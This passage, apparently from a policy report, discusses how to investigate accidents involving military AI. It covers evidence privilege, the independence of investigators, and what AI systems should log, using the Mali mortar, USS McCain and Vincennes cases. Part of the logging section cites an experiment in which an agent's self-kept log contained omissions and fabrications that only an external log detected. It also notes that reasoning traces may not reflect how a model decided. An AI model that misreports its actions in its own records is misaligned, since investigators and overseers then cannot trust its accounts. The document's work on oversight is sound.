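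Defenders of the promise can reply that without it, the vendor might tell nobody about the defect, which would then remain in use. They can also point out that a confidential statement does not make the vendor's earlier bug reports or test results privileged. The accident board can still ask for these records, but it has to know they exist and be able to understand them. It may bring in a contractor's staff as experts only if there is no sign that the contractor was at fault or has a conflict of interest. For some models, this restriction could rule out everyone with the necessary knowledge.

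These replies justify protecting what individual engineers volunteer after an accident, but not records the vendor made before it. A contract could require the vendor to preserve those records and give both boards identical copies. The promise would then encourage engineers to explain the records without letting the company hide them.

### When every copy has the same fault

Copies of an AI model share its faults, so an accident involving one copy concerns everyone who uses that version or lives where it operates. Most of these people cannot read the safety board's report. If its findings stay confidential, the third premise is in doubt, because the people at risk may know the facts of one accident without learning that the same thing could happen to them.

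The US rules do allow the armed forces to share warnings. Safety staff can "sanitise" a report by removing names, dates, places and anything else that identifies the accident, after which the remaining findings are no longer privileged. Contractors may see privileged findings to correct a defect, but their lawyers and public relations staff may not. For every recommendation, the safety board must also write a non-privileged sentence that describes the hazard. For Kwik's drones, the board could use this sentence to describe the clothing pattern and the angle without revealing who reported the problem.

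These measures work best inside the US military. Some accidents are so well known or unusual that editing cannot hide which one a report describes. Contractors may use privileged information only to prevent accidents within the US Department of Defense, so an engineer who learned of a fault from a safety board might not be free to warn a foreign army that used the same model.

The privilege can also make it harder to hold anyone responsible for a second accident. If Kwik is right that earlier reports can make a failure foreseeable, investigators need to prove that a commander had received them. But if the commander learned of the fault only from a privileged report, the Air Force cannot use that report as evidence in disciplinary proceedings. The Air Force could avoid this by also sending the warning as an ordinary order to the units concerned.

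The third premise has a further problem. The accident board may receive every log and still fail to find the fault, because finding it takes scarce expertise and many tests. Giving the board the facts is then a poor substitute for giving it the finding. Civil aviation and British Service Inquiries both publish findings, so safety investigations can be run without keeping every finding closed. Investigators may write less frankly for publication, and readers may guess who supplied the information. These risks are a reason to withhold findings that rest on confidential statements, but a much weaker reason to withhold technical findings that logs and tests support on their own.

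### Which AI evidence should be privileged

The table applies this reasoning to typical evidence. It departs from current US rules by opening some of the safety board's technical findings. An item that is not privileged should go to the accident board, but the public may not see it because it may still be classified or contain trade secrets.

| Evidence | Privileged? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Logs and sensor recordings | No | The system creates them automatically, without any promise. |
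| Model version, settings and training records | No | They are the equivalent of wreckage, and the accident board needs them for its own replay. |
| Test results from before the accident | No | The vendor or the military produced them as part of its normal work. |
| Plain replay on the recorded inputs | No | It shows how the system behaves, not what investigators think. |
| Further tests to explore a theory | Partly | The choice of tests can reveal the board's reasoning, but engineers' measurements resemble the mechanics' findings in *Machin*. |
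| Interviews with users | Only under a promise | Users may otherwise hide mistakes or pressure from superiors. |
| Interviews with vendor engineers | Only under a promise | The promise should cover what they volunteer, not the company's existing records. |
| The board's drafts and deliberations | Yes | Members need to be able to suggest and reject explanations freely. |
| The board's final analysis | Partly | Passages that rely on confidential statements should stay closed, but not technical findings that logs and tests support on their own. |
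| Warning about a fault in other copies | No | People at risk need it, and it can leave out who reported the fault. |

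## Independence and technical expertise of the investigators

Investigators must be able to interpret the logs, test results and interviews, and be free to report what they find. These requirements often conflict, because the people who know a military AI system best are usually those who built, tested, bought or used it.

Investigators can have three kinds of independence. They are independent of the unit involved if they took no part in the events and do not answer to its commander. They are independent of the chain of command if the officials who approve the report cannot change its findings or limit what the investigators ask. They are independent of the vendor if they can reach a conclusion about the system without relying on the company's money or guidance. An inquiry may have one kind and lack another. For example, a general from a distant command may have no ties to the unit that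 carried out a strike but still need the vendor's engineers to explain the logs.

### Three models and their powers

A board inside the service, such as the US Air Force's safety and accident boards, is the quickest to set up. Its members know the equipment, and commanders can order their personnel to hand over records. According to the US Air Force's *Participation in a Military or Civil Aircraft Accident Safety Investigation* (2004), an instruction issued jointly with the Army, Navy and Coast Guard, the authority for such investigations comes from the secretary of the service, its civilian head. The board therefore belongs to the organisation whose purchasing, training and orders it may have to criticise. What it can get from a vendor usually depends on the contract.

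A commander can instead appoint a general from another command. After a US gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015 and killed 42 people, the US commander in Afghanistan chose three generals from outside his command. Generals can question senior commanders more easily than a junior investigator could. But these generals reported to the commander who had appointed them, and appointing a general gives an investigation no extra power over a vendor. Armed forces also do not choose generals for their knowledge of machine learning, so the general needs technical advisers, and their independence matters as much as the general's.

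The third model is a permanent civil body that gets its powers from a statute. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil transport accidents and can compel witnesses to testify. The Dutch Safety Board's remit also includes the armed forces.

| Model | Independent of the unit? | Independent of the chain of command? | Power over the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
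| Board inside the service | Yes, if its members come from other units | No | Mainly through the contract |
| General from another command | Yes | Only partly, because the report goes back to whoever ordered it | Mainly through the contract |
| Standing civil body | Yes | Yes, unless a minister can stop the inquiry | Legal power to demand testimony or records |

### The Dutch Safety Board and the mortar accident in Mali

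The *Rijkswet Onderzoeksraad voor veiligheid* (2004), the law that created the Dutch board, lets it decide for itself whether to investigate an accident involving the defence ministry's people or equipment. Its investigators may demand information, copy records and take objects away for examination, but they need the defence minister's agreement to enter military sites. Everyone must cooperate, apart from some people bound by professional secrecy. The board's own statement of these powers (Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid, 2023) lists data carriers among the things investigators may take, which would matter in an AI case.

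On 6 July 2016, Dutch soldiers on a UN mission were practising with a mortar near Kidal in Mali when a shell exploded inside the tube. Two soldiers died and a third was badly wounded. The case involved no AI, but several bodies investigated the explosion and disagreed about its cause, so their investigations can be compared.

After a mortar accident in Mali, the Chief of Defence ordered a report for internal use from the army's own board. That report, the Koninklijke Landmacht's *Rapportage Commissie van Onderzoek* (2017), attributed the accident to a mechanical defect caused by a production fault. In *Mortierongeval Mali* (2017), the Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid instead concluded that unstable compounds had formed inside the shell, and that a safety plate had failed to stop the explosion from spreading to the main charge. Heat and possibly moisture had made this more likely.

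A production fault would have put most of the responsibility on the manufacturer. The Safety Board instead traced the accident back to the ministry, which had bought the shells in a hurry in 2006. The ministry assumed the US Army used the shells, so it skipped the usual tests. According to the contract, the US Army did not use them, and the US government could not guarantee their quality or safety. In Mali, the ministry stored the shells in a metal container that often grew hotter than the manufacturer allowed.

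In 2019 the ministry's centre of expertise on weapons and munitions challenged the Safety Board's conclusion, arguing that the fragments the board had examined came from a different shell. Prosecutors asked a munitions expert at the British defence ministry to compare the two explanations. The expert rated the board's explanation, the formation of copper azide, as more than 90% reliable and the centre's as less than 1%, according to the Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid's *Mortierongeval Mali 2016* (2022). The Safety Board reopened its own inquiry and confirmed its findings.

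The centre had the necessary expertise, but it had also issued the advice on using the shells before they entered service and been involved in the army's inquiry. In 2018 defence staff dismantled 1,138 leftover shells and found oxidation on 247 of the 270 fuze closures from the batch involved in the accident. The centre's report to the minister included the measurements but left out these observations, and nobody passed them to the Safety Board or the British expert. An AI inquiry would face the same conflict of interest if it relied on the test office that had approved the model. Investigators should therefore be independent of the military's own testers as well as the vendor.

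Legal powers did not prevent the loss of evidence either. At the ministry's request, Safety Board investigators flew to Mali to examine 41 remaining shells, but nobody there could find them. The ministry later said it had destroyed them months earlier, despite a block on that ammunition. An internal inquiry found that 35 shells had been destroyed after a miscommunication and eight were missing. The Safety Board investigators also could not find out who had decided to sign the purchase contract without the safety information, because the documents were unavailable and the people involved did not remember.

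Under Dutch law, board members and staff must pass security vetting, and soldiers on secondment work on military cases under the board's direction. The defence minister can mark information as confidential, which allows the board to use it but not publish it. The board must also omit from its report anything that could harm national security. If omitted information is essential to the analysis, the board may send it, with the conclusions and recommendations based on it, to the body that has to act on them. The Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid's *Bijlagen Mortierongeval Mali* (2017) explains that the board sent its draft on the Mali accident to the minister, the Chief of Defence and the ministry's top official before publication. The board corrected factual errors and published its reasons for rejecting other comments, so the ministry could not remove a finding without public notice.

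An outside chair is not enough to make an inquiry independent if the ministry under investigation writes and supervises the assignment. The Dutch defence minister and the Chief of Defence resigned after the Safety Board's report, according to DW's *Dutch defense minister resigns over peacekeeper deaths* (2017). Before she left, the minister promised an inquiry into negligent or blameworthy conduct, which the Safety Board does not examine. An outside chair led that inquiry, but it considered only the organisation and never judged individuals. The Commissie van onderzoek mortierongeval Mali (2025), set up to complete the work, found that the ministry had worded the assignment loosely and that its top officials had allowed the inquiry to depart from what parliament and the families expected. The new commission identified 14 individual actions that had clearly contributed to the risk and judged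 three of them blameworthy.

The Safety Board's independence has limits. The 2004 law excludes the armed forces' actions in war or armed conflict and during operations to uphold the international legal order. The board was able to investigate an exercise in Mali, but it left safety in combat and the decision to send troops outside its inquiry. It could therefore investigate a drone crash in training, but probably not a wartime drone strike on the wrong house. The interior minister can also forbid an investigation for overriding reasons of national security.

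### Norway and the frigate *Helge Ingstad*

On 8 November 2018, the Norwegian frigate *Helge Ingstad* collided with the tanker *Sola TS* near Bergen and later sank. According to Cyprus Shipping News, Norway's standing civil and defence accident boards investigated jointly with the Maltese and Spanish authorities. The tanker sailed under the Maltese flag, and the Spanish company Navantia had built the frigate. In the first report on the collision, the civil board states that it may not apportion blame (Accident Investigation Board Norway, 2019).

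The defence board supplied investigators who regularly worked on military accidents, so the civil investigators did not have to rely on the navy to explain its own ship. The team published its findings in two parts, both translated into English, even though they concerned a warship. The first part covered events up to the collision and made 15 recommendations. Norway then merged the two boards into the Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority, which published the second part, *Part two report on the collision between the frigate HNoMS 'Helge Ingstad'* (2021), with 28 more recommendations.

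The inquiry's findings about the vendor changed. Three weeks after the collision, a preliminary report suggested that leaks between watertight compartments might have caused the sinking. Naval Today covered that report under the headline *Norwegian report blames shipbuilder for frigate sinking, watchstanders for collision*. The final report concluded that the ship could have stayed afloat if the crew had closed its doors and hatches before leaving. Its recommendations went to the navy and the defence materiel agency, according to Mönch's *Report Makes No Recommendation For Builder Navantia*. The early warning still made sense, because Norway had four more frigates of the same class in service. An inquiry into an AI model could likewise warn other users about a suspected defect before establishing whether the defect caused the accident.

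### The collision of USS *John S. McCain*

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the US destroyer *John S. McCain* was heading into the crowded Singapore Strait at 18 knots. The sailor at the helm was handling both steering and speed and seemed to be struggling, so the commanding officer ordered a second sailor at the next console to take over the speed controls. While transferring the speed controls on the touch screens, the crew unknowingly transferred the steering too.

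The first sailor reported a loss of steering, although the steering was working at the other console. The commanding officer ordered the ship to slow down, but the second sailor reduced power on only one of the two propeller shafts. This turned the destroyer further towards the tanker *Alnic MC*. The ships collided at 5:24. According to the NTSB, ten US sailors died, 48 were injured, and the damage to the destroyer exceeded $100 million.

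The Navy published its account ten weeks later, together with its findings on the USS *Fitzgerald* collision, which had killed seven sailors that June. It called both collisions preventable. The Navy's summary, reproduced in USNI News' *USS Fitzgerald, USS John S. McCain Collision Report* (2017), attributed the *McCain* collision mainly to complacency, overconfidence and failure to follow procedures. It also noted that the crew knew too little about the console. *McCain*'s commanding officer pleaded guilty to negligence in May 2018.

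In August 2019, the NTSB reported that the probable cause was the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate operating procedures. It also examined the console, and one of its findings, reprinted by PassageMaker, was that the design of the touch-screen system made the crew's errors more likely. Professional Mariner reported that the ship had been using a control mode in which one station could take over the steering unintentionally and without the other's agreement.

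Both inquiries criticised the training. The NTSB also found that the crew had lost track of the situation, had not followed the emergency steps for a loss of steering and had failed to warn nearby ships by radio. But the Navy treated the console mainly as equipment the crew should have understood, while the NTSB also asked why it was so easy to misuse. A lesson sheet from the Naval Safety Command still lists "inadequate compliance with operating procedures" among the causes, whereas the NTSB considered the procedures themselves inadequate, a problem that stricter compliance would not have solved.

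Independence may not explain the whole difference. The NTSB also had almost two years to investigate and long experience with human error in transport. Navy officials announced that they would replace the touch screens on destroyers with mechanical controls in the same month the NTSB's report came out. Crews had also complained about the screens, so the report was not the only reason for the change.

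*Machine Failing*, an article by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, traces military accidents involving software, including that of the *McCain*, to how armed forces buy and develop the software. If developers settle the requirements early and hear from users only near the end, a confusing design can reach the fleet even though it meets every requirement. To test this explanation, investigators need the contract, the design reviews and users' complaints as well as the log from the day of the accident.

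### US limits on joint military and civil inquiries

The NTSB had a role in the *McCain* case because the destroyer hit a merchant ship. The 2004 joint instruction makes a similar distinction for aircraft. It rules out a military-civil investigation with shared responsibility because the agencies have different rules on witnesses, analysis and publication. For example, a military safety board may promise a witness confidentiality, while the relevant parts of what a witness tells the NTSB become public.

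If an accident involves both a civil and a military aircraft, the NTSB investigates and has first claim to the evidence. The armed forces can run their own inquiries at the same time and send representatives to the NTSB investigation, but those representatives cannot be responsible for the military inquiry.

If only military aircraft are involved, the service investigates. It may invite the NTSB or the Federal Aviation Administration, the civil aviation regulator, to take part, for example when the aircraft has a civilian equivalent. Their staff can examine non-privileged evidence and propose findings. They cannot attend the board's deliberations or see privileged documents, and they can join confidential interviews only if the board considers their expertise essential and the service's safety centre agrees.

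The instruction does not cover decision-support systems. Its reasoning would still apply if a vendor sold the same AI model to an army and to hospitals, since a fault the army found could also endanger civilian users. But the NTSB would not take part in investigating a US strike abroad that involved no civil aircraft or ship.

### The people an AI inquiry needs

The **machine-learning engineer** reruns the model, designs more tests and works out whether an error came from the model or from its inputs. For Kwik's drones, the engineer would vary the clothing and the camera angle until the misclassification reappeared. The engineer should not have helped build or approve the system.

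A **data provenance analyst** traces where the training data, the entries in a target database and the evidence itself came from, who changed them and when someone last checked them. The Mali inquiry needed this skill when the ministry's experts questioned the origin of the fragments. The Safety Board traced a brown paper bag from the accident site to the military police, relying partly on body-camera footage of a soldier picking up one of the objects in it.

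A board needs a human-factors specialist to examine how the display, workload and training influenced the users. Without one, it may record that an officer approved a target after four seconds but overlook that the screen hid the age of the data.

A targeting officer from another command can explain which checks the planners should have made and whether they had time for them. Without that explanation, an engineer might mistake a normal military shortcut for a serious lapse, or the reverse.

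The lawyer identifies the legal duties that applied and keeps privileged material away from the accountability investigation. If there are two boards, each needs its own lawyer.

Few people can do more than one of these jobs well. The Dutch Safety Board faced a similar problem. It commissioned tests from a forensic institute and a research organisation, then asked two other munitions experts and a NATO safety centre to check the technical work. Its advisory committee included a sales director from the arms manufacturer Rheinmetall, who served in a personal capacity, but the board kept responsibility for the report. An AI inquiry could also use industry experts if it disclosed their employers and had somebody else check their work.

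All these people need a security clearance at the right level and permission to see the particular programme. The 2004 instruction makes the president of a military board responsible for checking this, and notes that not all NTSB and FAA staff have clearances. When the NTSB leads, it and the military first decide whether classified material is central or incidental to the accident, and then restrict access accordingly. A secret sensor may be incidental to a crash, but the intelligence that went into the software will often be central to a mistaken strike. An uncleared engineer investigating such a strike could do little more than test the model on substitute data.

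### How vendor engineers can take part

The NTSB's party system lets investigators use a company's knowledge without giving it control of the investigation. Companies whose products were involved in an accident can send specialists to help examine wreckage and retrieve data, but NTSB investigators lead the working groups and can dismiss a company that behaves improperly. Representatives of insurers and people claiming damages may not take part. The companies must leave when the investigators begin to analyse the cause, but they may still propose findings in writing, and these proposals become part of the record.

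In an AI inquiry, vendor engineers could explain the log format, help set up the correct version of the model and point out mistakes in a test. The board's own engineer should choose the tests, run them or watch them run, and keep the raw results. Otherwise the vendor could steer the inquiry by suggesting only tests the model is likely to pass. The board should also put technical questions to the engineers directly, since answers that go through the company's lawyers may leave out anything nobody asked about.

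This arrangement works less well for AI than for wreckage, because an outside engineer may need the vendor's help to run the model at all, while an outside metallurgist can examine a broken part without the manufacturer. The contract should therefore guarantee, before any accident, that investigators will have access to the model's weights and code. If the board still needs the vendor's help, its report should state which results it could not check independently.

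### Present capacity in the United States

The US Department of Defense already has too few people for related work. In 2022, it chose an office to oversee responsible use of AI. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the office had filled only three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026.

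In May 2025, the Secretary of Defense ordered immediate staff cuts at the office that oversees operational testing, which checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The office had 173 weapon programmes on its oversight list that year. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the remaining staff had to take on more programmes, some in fields they did not know. They told GAO that the cuts made weapons more likely to reach the forces with undocumented shortcomings. A halted support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months, and the loss of secure workspaces made it harder to work with classified information.

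The cuts affect accident inquiries even though neither office exists to conduct them. If testers document fewer weaknesses, investigators will find it harder to establish what commanders could have foreseen. The testing office is also one of the few places where an inquiry could find government experts who do not work for the vendor or the unit involved.

### A standing board for AI accidents

In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, modelled partly on the NTSB, to oversee and investigate important civilian algorithms. A military version would have permanent staff and legal power to demand records from vendors. The main objections concern cost, security clearances and speed.

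The cost objection is mostly about staffing. A department that cannot fill ten posts would struggle to staff a new board, which would compete with existing offices for the same engineers. However, a small permanent team that borrows targeting officers and other experts for each case, as the Dutch law allows, would need fewer of these specialists in total than separate boards set up by each service after every accident.

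The need for security clearances is a stronger argument against a civil panel assembled after an accident than against a standing board, whose staff could pass vetting in advance. Some programmes are so secret that even vetted staff would need special permission. The law could give a few named board members a right of access to these programmes, so that the officials who run them could not keep investigators out.

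Independent boards tend to take longer than the services' own investigators. The Dutch Safety Board took about 14 months over the Mali accident, although its legal target is 12, while the army's board finished in under eight. The Navy reported on the *McCain* in ten weeks and the NTSB in two years. Commanders cannot wait that long to decide whether to keep using a suspect model, but they can decide before the final report. The Dutch ministry stopped using the mortar while the Safety Board investigated, and the Norwegian investigators issued their first warning within three weeks. A board inside the service could secure the evidence and recommend immediate restrictions, while the standing board would have first claim on the evidence and take the time to find the cause.

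The hardest question is whether the standing board should investigate combat. If it followed the Dutch law, it would examine training crashes but not the strikes most likely to kill civilians. Governments may refuse to let a civil body judge military operations during a war. A narrower mandate would be easier for them to accept. The board could establish what the system did, what information it gave its users and whether the vendor or the military knew of any fault, and leave others to judge whether the attack was lawful. After a strike like the one in Minab, it could at least determine whether AI had played a part.

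## What an AI system must record

Even an independent board with the right experts can examine only what the system saved. The shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 is an early example of how much a recording can change an inquiry, and of what it can miss. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down the Airbus, which was on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and killed all of the roughly 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft automatically, but it was not AI in the modern sense, and the captain made the decision to fire.

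### The tapes from USS *Vincennes*

The airliner was in the air for about seven minutes. It had taken off from an airport that Iran's air force also used, and the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Crew members identified the aircraft as an F-14 fighter, and it did not answer the ship's radio warnings. In the 20 to 30 seconds before the captain's decision, a console operator reported that the aircraft was descending as it approached.

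The ship's magnetic tapes showed that the airliner climbed steadily from take-off until the first missile hit it at 13,500 feet, according to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. The altitude transmitted by the airliner's transponder also rose. Several of the ship's crew nevertheless remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet. One of them may have been remembering the altitude of the wreck, which the tapes showed falling through 7,800 feet 33 seconds after the missile hit.

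The first public account had followed the crew's version. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared it with Fogarty's findings. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had said the aircraft was diving outside its normal air corridor, but Fogarty found that it was climbing inside the corridor. Without the tapes, investigators would have had to weigh the memories of the *Vincennes* crew against those of sailors on the frigate *Sides*, who remembered the aircraft climbing.

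The data also helped to explain the mistaken identification. An operator had picked up a transponder code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, while the ship's computers held only a civilian code for the airliner. Analysts found that the operator had selected the airliner's symbol near Bandar Abbas and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. The device that read the codes kept reading signals from the area around the airport instead of following the symbol as it moved, and a military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the code. The analysts could not have reached this explanation from radar data without also knowing what the operator had done at the console.

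The tapes held the button presses at many consoles, but the Navy could not extract data from the display system, so nobody could determine what the captain and two of his senior officers had done at their own positions. Their large screens could not show altitude in real time, so they had to look it up on a smaller display or rely on what others told them. Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. The correct altitude was in the system, but the tapes did not show whether any of the three had called it up. An AI system's log should cover the whole path from the sensor to the person who decides, including what that person's screen showed.

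### The ethical black box

Large aircraft have carried flight recorders since 1958. In 2017 the researchers Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an equivalent for robots, which they called an ethical black box. Like a flight recorder, it would store what the machine sensed and did, but it would also store what the software decided. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) left open which data the device should record, how often, over what period, and how to protect people's privacy.

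*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) sets out a draft standard for recording data from social robots, which are designed to interact with people. It specifies that data should flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour. The format has separate fields for the position a motor was told to take and the position it took, so investigators can distinguish a bad decision from a jammed motor. It also stores the robot's time next to the recorder's, in case the two clocks disagree.

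The draft makes almost all the operational data optional, including the robot's decisions and the reasons for them. A manufacturer could comply with a log that contained little more than times and checksums. A military contract would have to make the optional fields compulsory, since a vendor that expects to be blamed for bad decisions has little reason to record them voluntarily.

Investigators still need to question witnesses even when a log is complete. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) staged an accident in which a volunteer wore a powered frame that supports the upper body. Other volunteers investigated it. They interviewed the wearer and witnesses, then considered their accounts alongside the black box data.

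### The log, item by item

The table lists what a military AI system should record. It applies to both autonomous weapons and decision-support systems, but a weapon that strikes without further human action will have fewer approvals to log.

| Item | What to save | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor input | The images, radar data or reports that the model received | What could the software have detected? |
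| Model and data version | The exact version of the model, the surrounding software and each database, with the date someone last checked the relevant entry | Which system failed, and how old was its information? |
| Outputs with confidence scores | Every detection or proposal, including those too weak to display | How did the software classify the target, and how close were the alternatives? |
| Options not shown | Proposals that the software left out, and the rule that removed them | Did the operator have a real choice? |
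| Settings | Thresholds, target profile, limits on area and time, operating mode, and who changed them | Did the system behave as its users had configured it? |
| Display | What was on the screen, and for how long | Could the operator have seen the problem? |
| Approvals and overrides | Who approved, rejected or altered which proposal, and when | Who made the last human decision, and about what? |
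| Clock source | Which clock stamped each record, and how far it may have been off | In what order did things happen? |

Confidence scores are most useful when the log includes the scores for alternative classifications. Suppose a drone strikes a bus after its software rated the vehicle as 55 per cent likely to be a military truck and 40 per cent likely to be a bus. If the log contains only the word "truck", investigators cannot see that the software had detected signs of a bus or that a higher confidence threshold would have prevented the strike.

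Records of the options not shown matter mainly for decision-support systems. If the software ranks forty possible targets and displays five, the officer chooses among those five. A recording of the screen would not show investigators whether the software had ranked a safer target sixth, or whether a filter had removed a warning about civilians to reduce clutter.

An approval record should establish exactly what the person approved. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a log for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by themselves. The log would store the approver's identity, the request as it appeared on the screen, the time, and a digital signature that ties the approval to that one action. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists a mismatch between the approved and the executed action among the problems that such records should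 expose. For example, an officer might approve a strike on one set of coordinates, which the planning software then changes.

Small clock errors can matter in an inquiry. The disputed altitude reports on the *Vincennes* came within 30 seconds of the decision to fire. If a drone's clock runs 30 seconds behind the one in the command post, a warning that arrived before an approval can appear to have arrived after it. Many military systems take their time from satellites, whose signals an enemy can jam, so the log should note when a system lost the signal and began to rely on its internal clock.

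A log's format affects how quickly investigators can use it. In tests on synthetic data, Bindschaedler and colleagues searched for safety checks and for tasks that one agent had passed to another. Searches of structured fields returned only relevant records. With a plain text search, about 1 per cent of the results were relevant for safety checks and 8 per cent for the passed tasks.

Investigators also need some information that the AI system will not hold. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* lists organisational records, such as design changes made after deployment, the risks that managers accepted, and the procedure for referring doubtful cases to a superior. The military should store these records under the same version numbers as the system's log, so that investigators can find the risk assessment for the software that was running at the time of the accident.

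### Additional records for a language model

A language model's answer depends on its whole input, and the user types only part of it. The developer usually adds standing instructions, called a system prompt, and other software may insert documents from a database. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that developers keep complete inputs and outputs for the model and for each component around it. For a model that advises officers on targeting, the record would include the officers' exact words, the system prompt and the full text of every document the software retrieved. A link is not enough, because someone may later edit or delete the document.

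If the model can use tools, such as a map service or a target database, the log needs to record each request, reply and error. If a request for recent imagery failed, the model may have used an old report instead, and its final answer might not mention this.

Sampling settings control the randomness in a model's output. The "temperature" determines how often the model picks a less likely word, and the "seed" is the number that starts the random sequence. Investigators need both to replay the output. The log must also contain the original output, because small differences in hardware can change the result even with the same settings.

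Researchers disagree about whether to record reasoning traces, the intermediate text that many models produce before they answer. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* would keep them because they can contain a false assumption or an explicit plan, though it warns that they do not always reflect how the model reached its answer. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave them out of their recorder. They argue that traces vary between models and versions, raise privacy and intellectual property concerns, and may be covered by vendor contracts that forbid customers to log them. A military can negotiate contracts that allow logging, and an unreliable trace is better than none, provided investigators treat it as a lead to check against the inputs and outputs.

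### Making changes to the log visible

The organisation that keeps the log may be the one that the log incriminates. A hash chain makes later changes detectable. A hash function turns any record into a short code, and even a small change to the record produces a different code. In a chain, each code also depends on the one before it:

`h_i = H(h_{i-1} || record_i)`

Here `h_i` is the code for record i, `H` is the hash function, and `||` means the software joins the previous code and the new record before applying the function.

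A toy example with three altitudes, 92, 100 and 112 in hundreds of feet, shows the effect. The code starts at zero. For each new record, the function multiplies the previous code by 31, adds the record and keeps the last three digits.

| Record | Original value | Original code | Value after tampering | Recomputed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 | 092 | 92 | 092 |
| 2 | 100 | 952 | 78 | 930 |
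| 3 | 112 | 624 | 112 | 942 |

Someone has changed the second altitude to 78, so that the aircraft appears to descend. The second and third codes no longer match, even though the third record is untouched. A forger could easily find other numbers that give 624 with this toy function, but this is not feasible with a real one such as SHA-256.

A forger who controls the whole log can recompute every code after the change, so the new chain looks consistent. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a log of this kind, notes that such a rewrite can be detected only by comparing the chain with a copy of the latest code held elsewhere. In the example, an outsider who had written down 624 would notice that the chain now ends in 942. The outsider learns nothing about the log's contents, so a military could deposit its codes every few minutes with an inspector general, a standing accident board or an ally.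 Bindschaedler and colleagues use a public blockchain, but they accept that simpler methods suffice when the parties agree in advance on someone to trust. Frequent public deposits could also reveal when a military's systems were active.

A hash chain proves only that nobody altered the records after the system wrote them. If the software left out an event or recorded a false one, the hashes still match. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 28 omissions and fabrications in a log kept by an agent's own software. A hash chain flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. The system that proposes or selects targets should therefore not be the only one keeping records. The weapon's release mechanism, the radio network and the command post's computers can each keep their own.

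A military that denies AI was involved in a strike can prove that no system proposed the target only if it has independent records that would have captured any such proposal. One authentic record can be enough to prove that a system did propose it.

### How much storage the log needs

Video takes up most of the storage. At 8 megabits (one megabyte) per second, a two-hour flight produces 7.2 gigabytes. If the software also saves 100 detections per frame, including weak ones, at 30 frames per second and 50 bytes per detection, that adds 150,000 bytes per second, or about 1.1 gigabytes over the flight. The total of 8.3 gigabytes fits on a cheap memory card.

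The hash chain adds little data and processing if the software chains one record per frame. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes for each event, so one record per frame would add 0.11 gigabytes for the flight. Chaining each detection separately would add 11 gigabytes, more than the video, and take about a seventh of a processor's time.

More seriously, a replay on compressed video may not reproduce the error. Video at 8 megabits per second only approximates what the camera captured, and image classifiers can react to differences that people do not notice. Two hours of uncompressed high-definition video would take up about 1.3 terabytes, too much for many small drones. But one minute takes up only 11 gigabytes, so a drone could keep uncompressed frames for the minute around each weapon release and compressed video for the rest.

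Text takes far less storage. If a language model that advises on targeting handles a thousand questions a day, and each comes with 400 kilobytes of instructions and documents, roughly the length of a novel, the daily log is 0.4 gigabytes. Storage is therefore not a good reason for a command post to keep only partial records of the model.

### Recorders in combat

*Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) proposes a recorder built to survive accidents, but a loitering munition is designed to explode, so it must transmit its most important records before impact. Full video needs a link of 8 megabits per second, while one 512-byte record each second needs about 4 kilobits per second, roughly a two-thousandth as much. Such a record could hold the munition's position, the leading classifications and their scores, and the current mode. The launcher can keep a copy of everything fixed before take-off,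 including the model, the target profile and the settings.

An enemy who captures a drone may learn from its log how the software recognises targets and how to deceive it. Encryption protects the log only if the key needed to read it is not on board. With public-key encryption, the drone carries a key that can only encrypt the records, and the key that decrypts them stays at headquarters. Automatic erasure would also keep the log from the enemy, but it would destroy evidence whenever a drone crashed on friendly ground.

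A drone whose link is jammed can store its records and send them when the link returns. If the records are numbered, the receiver can tell how many are missing. But if the enemy jams a munition's link until the munition explodes, the last part of its log is lost, and investigators have only the launch records and whatever other sensors recorded. Commanders know this can happen, so they should decide before launch whether they are willing to let a weapon choose targets when nobody will be able to reconstruct its choice.

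Recorders with limited space overwrite the oldest data first. *Robot Accident Investigation* gives typical capacities of 17 to 25 hours for aircraft and as little as 30 seconds for cars. Thirty seconds can be enough for a car because a crash is easy to detect, but a drone that kills the wrong person may fly home without registering anything unusual. The system should therefore automatically protect the data from just before and after every weapon release, whether or not anyone thinks something went wrong.

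Power can also fail before the system has saved the last few records. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) studies when software may treat the record of a decision as safely stored and recoverable. The strictest rule, to save the record before acting, makes sense for a planned strike, which can be delayed if a disk is faulty. A ship under missile attack has no time to wait, so its defences should fire anyway and mark the gap in the log.

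### How long to keep the records

Harm from a strike can come to light slowly. In Kwik's invented case of the targeting adviser, an outside organisation exposed the errors after a month. Inquiries into the 2016 mortar accident in Mali were still producing findings in 2025. Retention periods designed for debugging software are much too short for inquiries that may start late or last for years.

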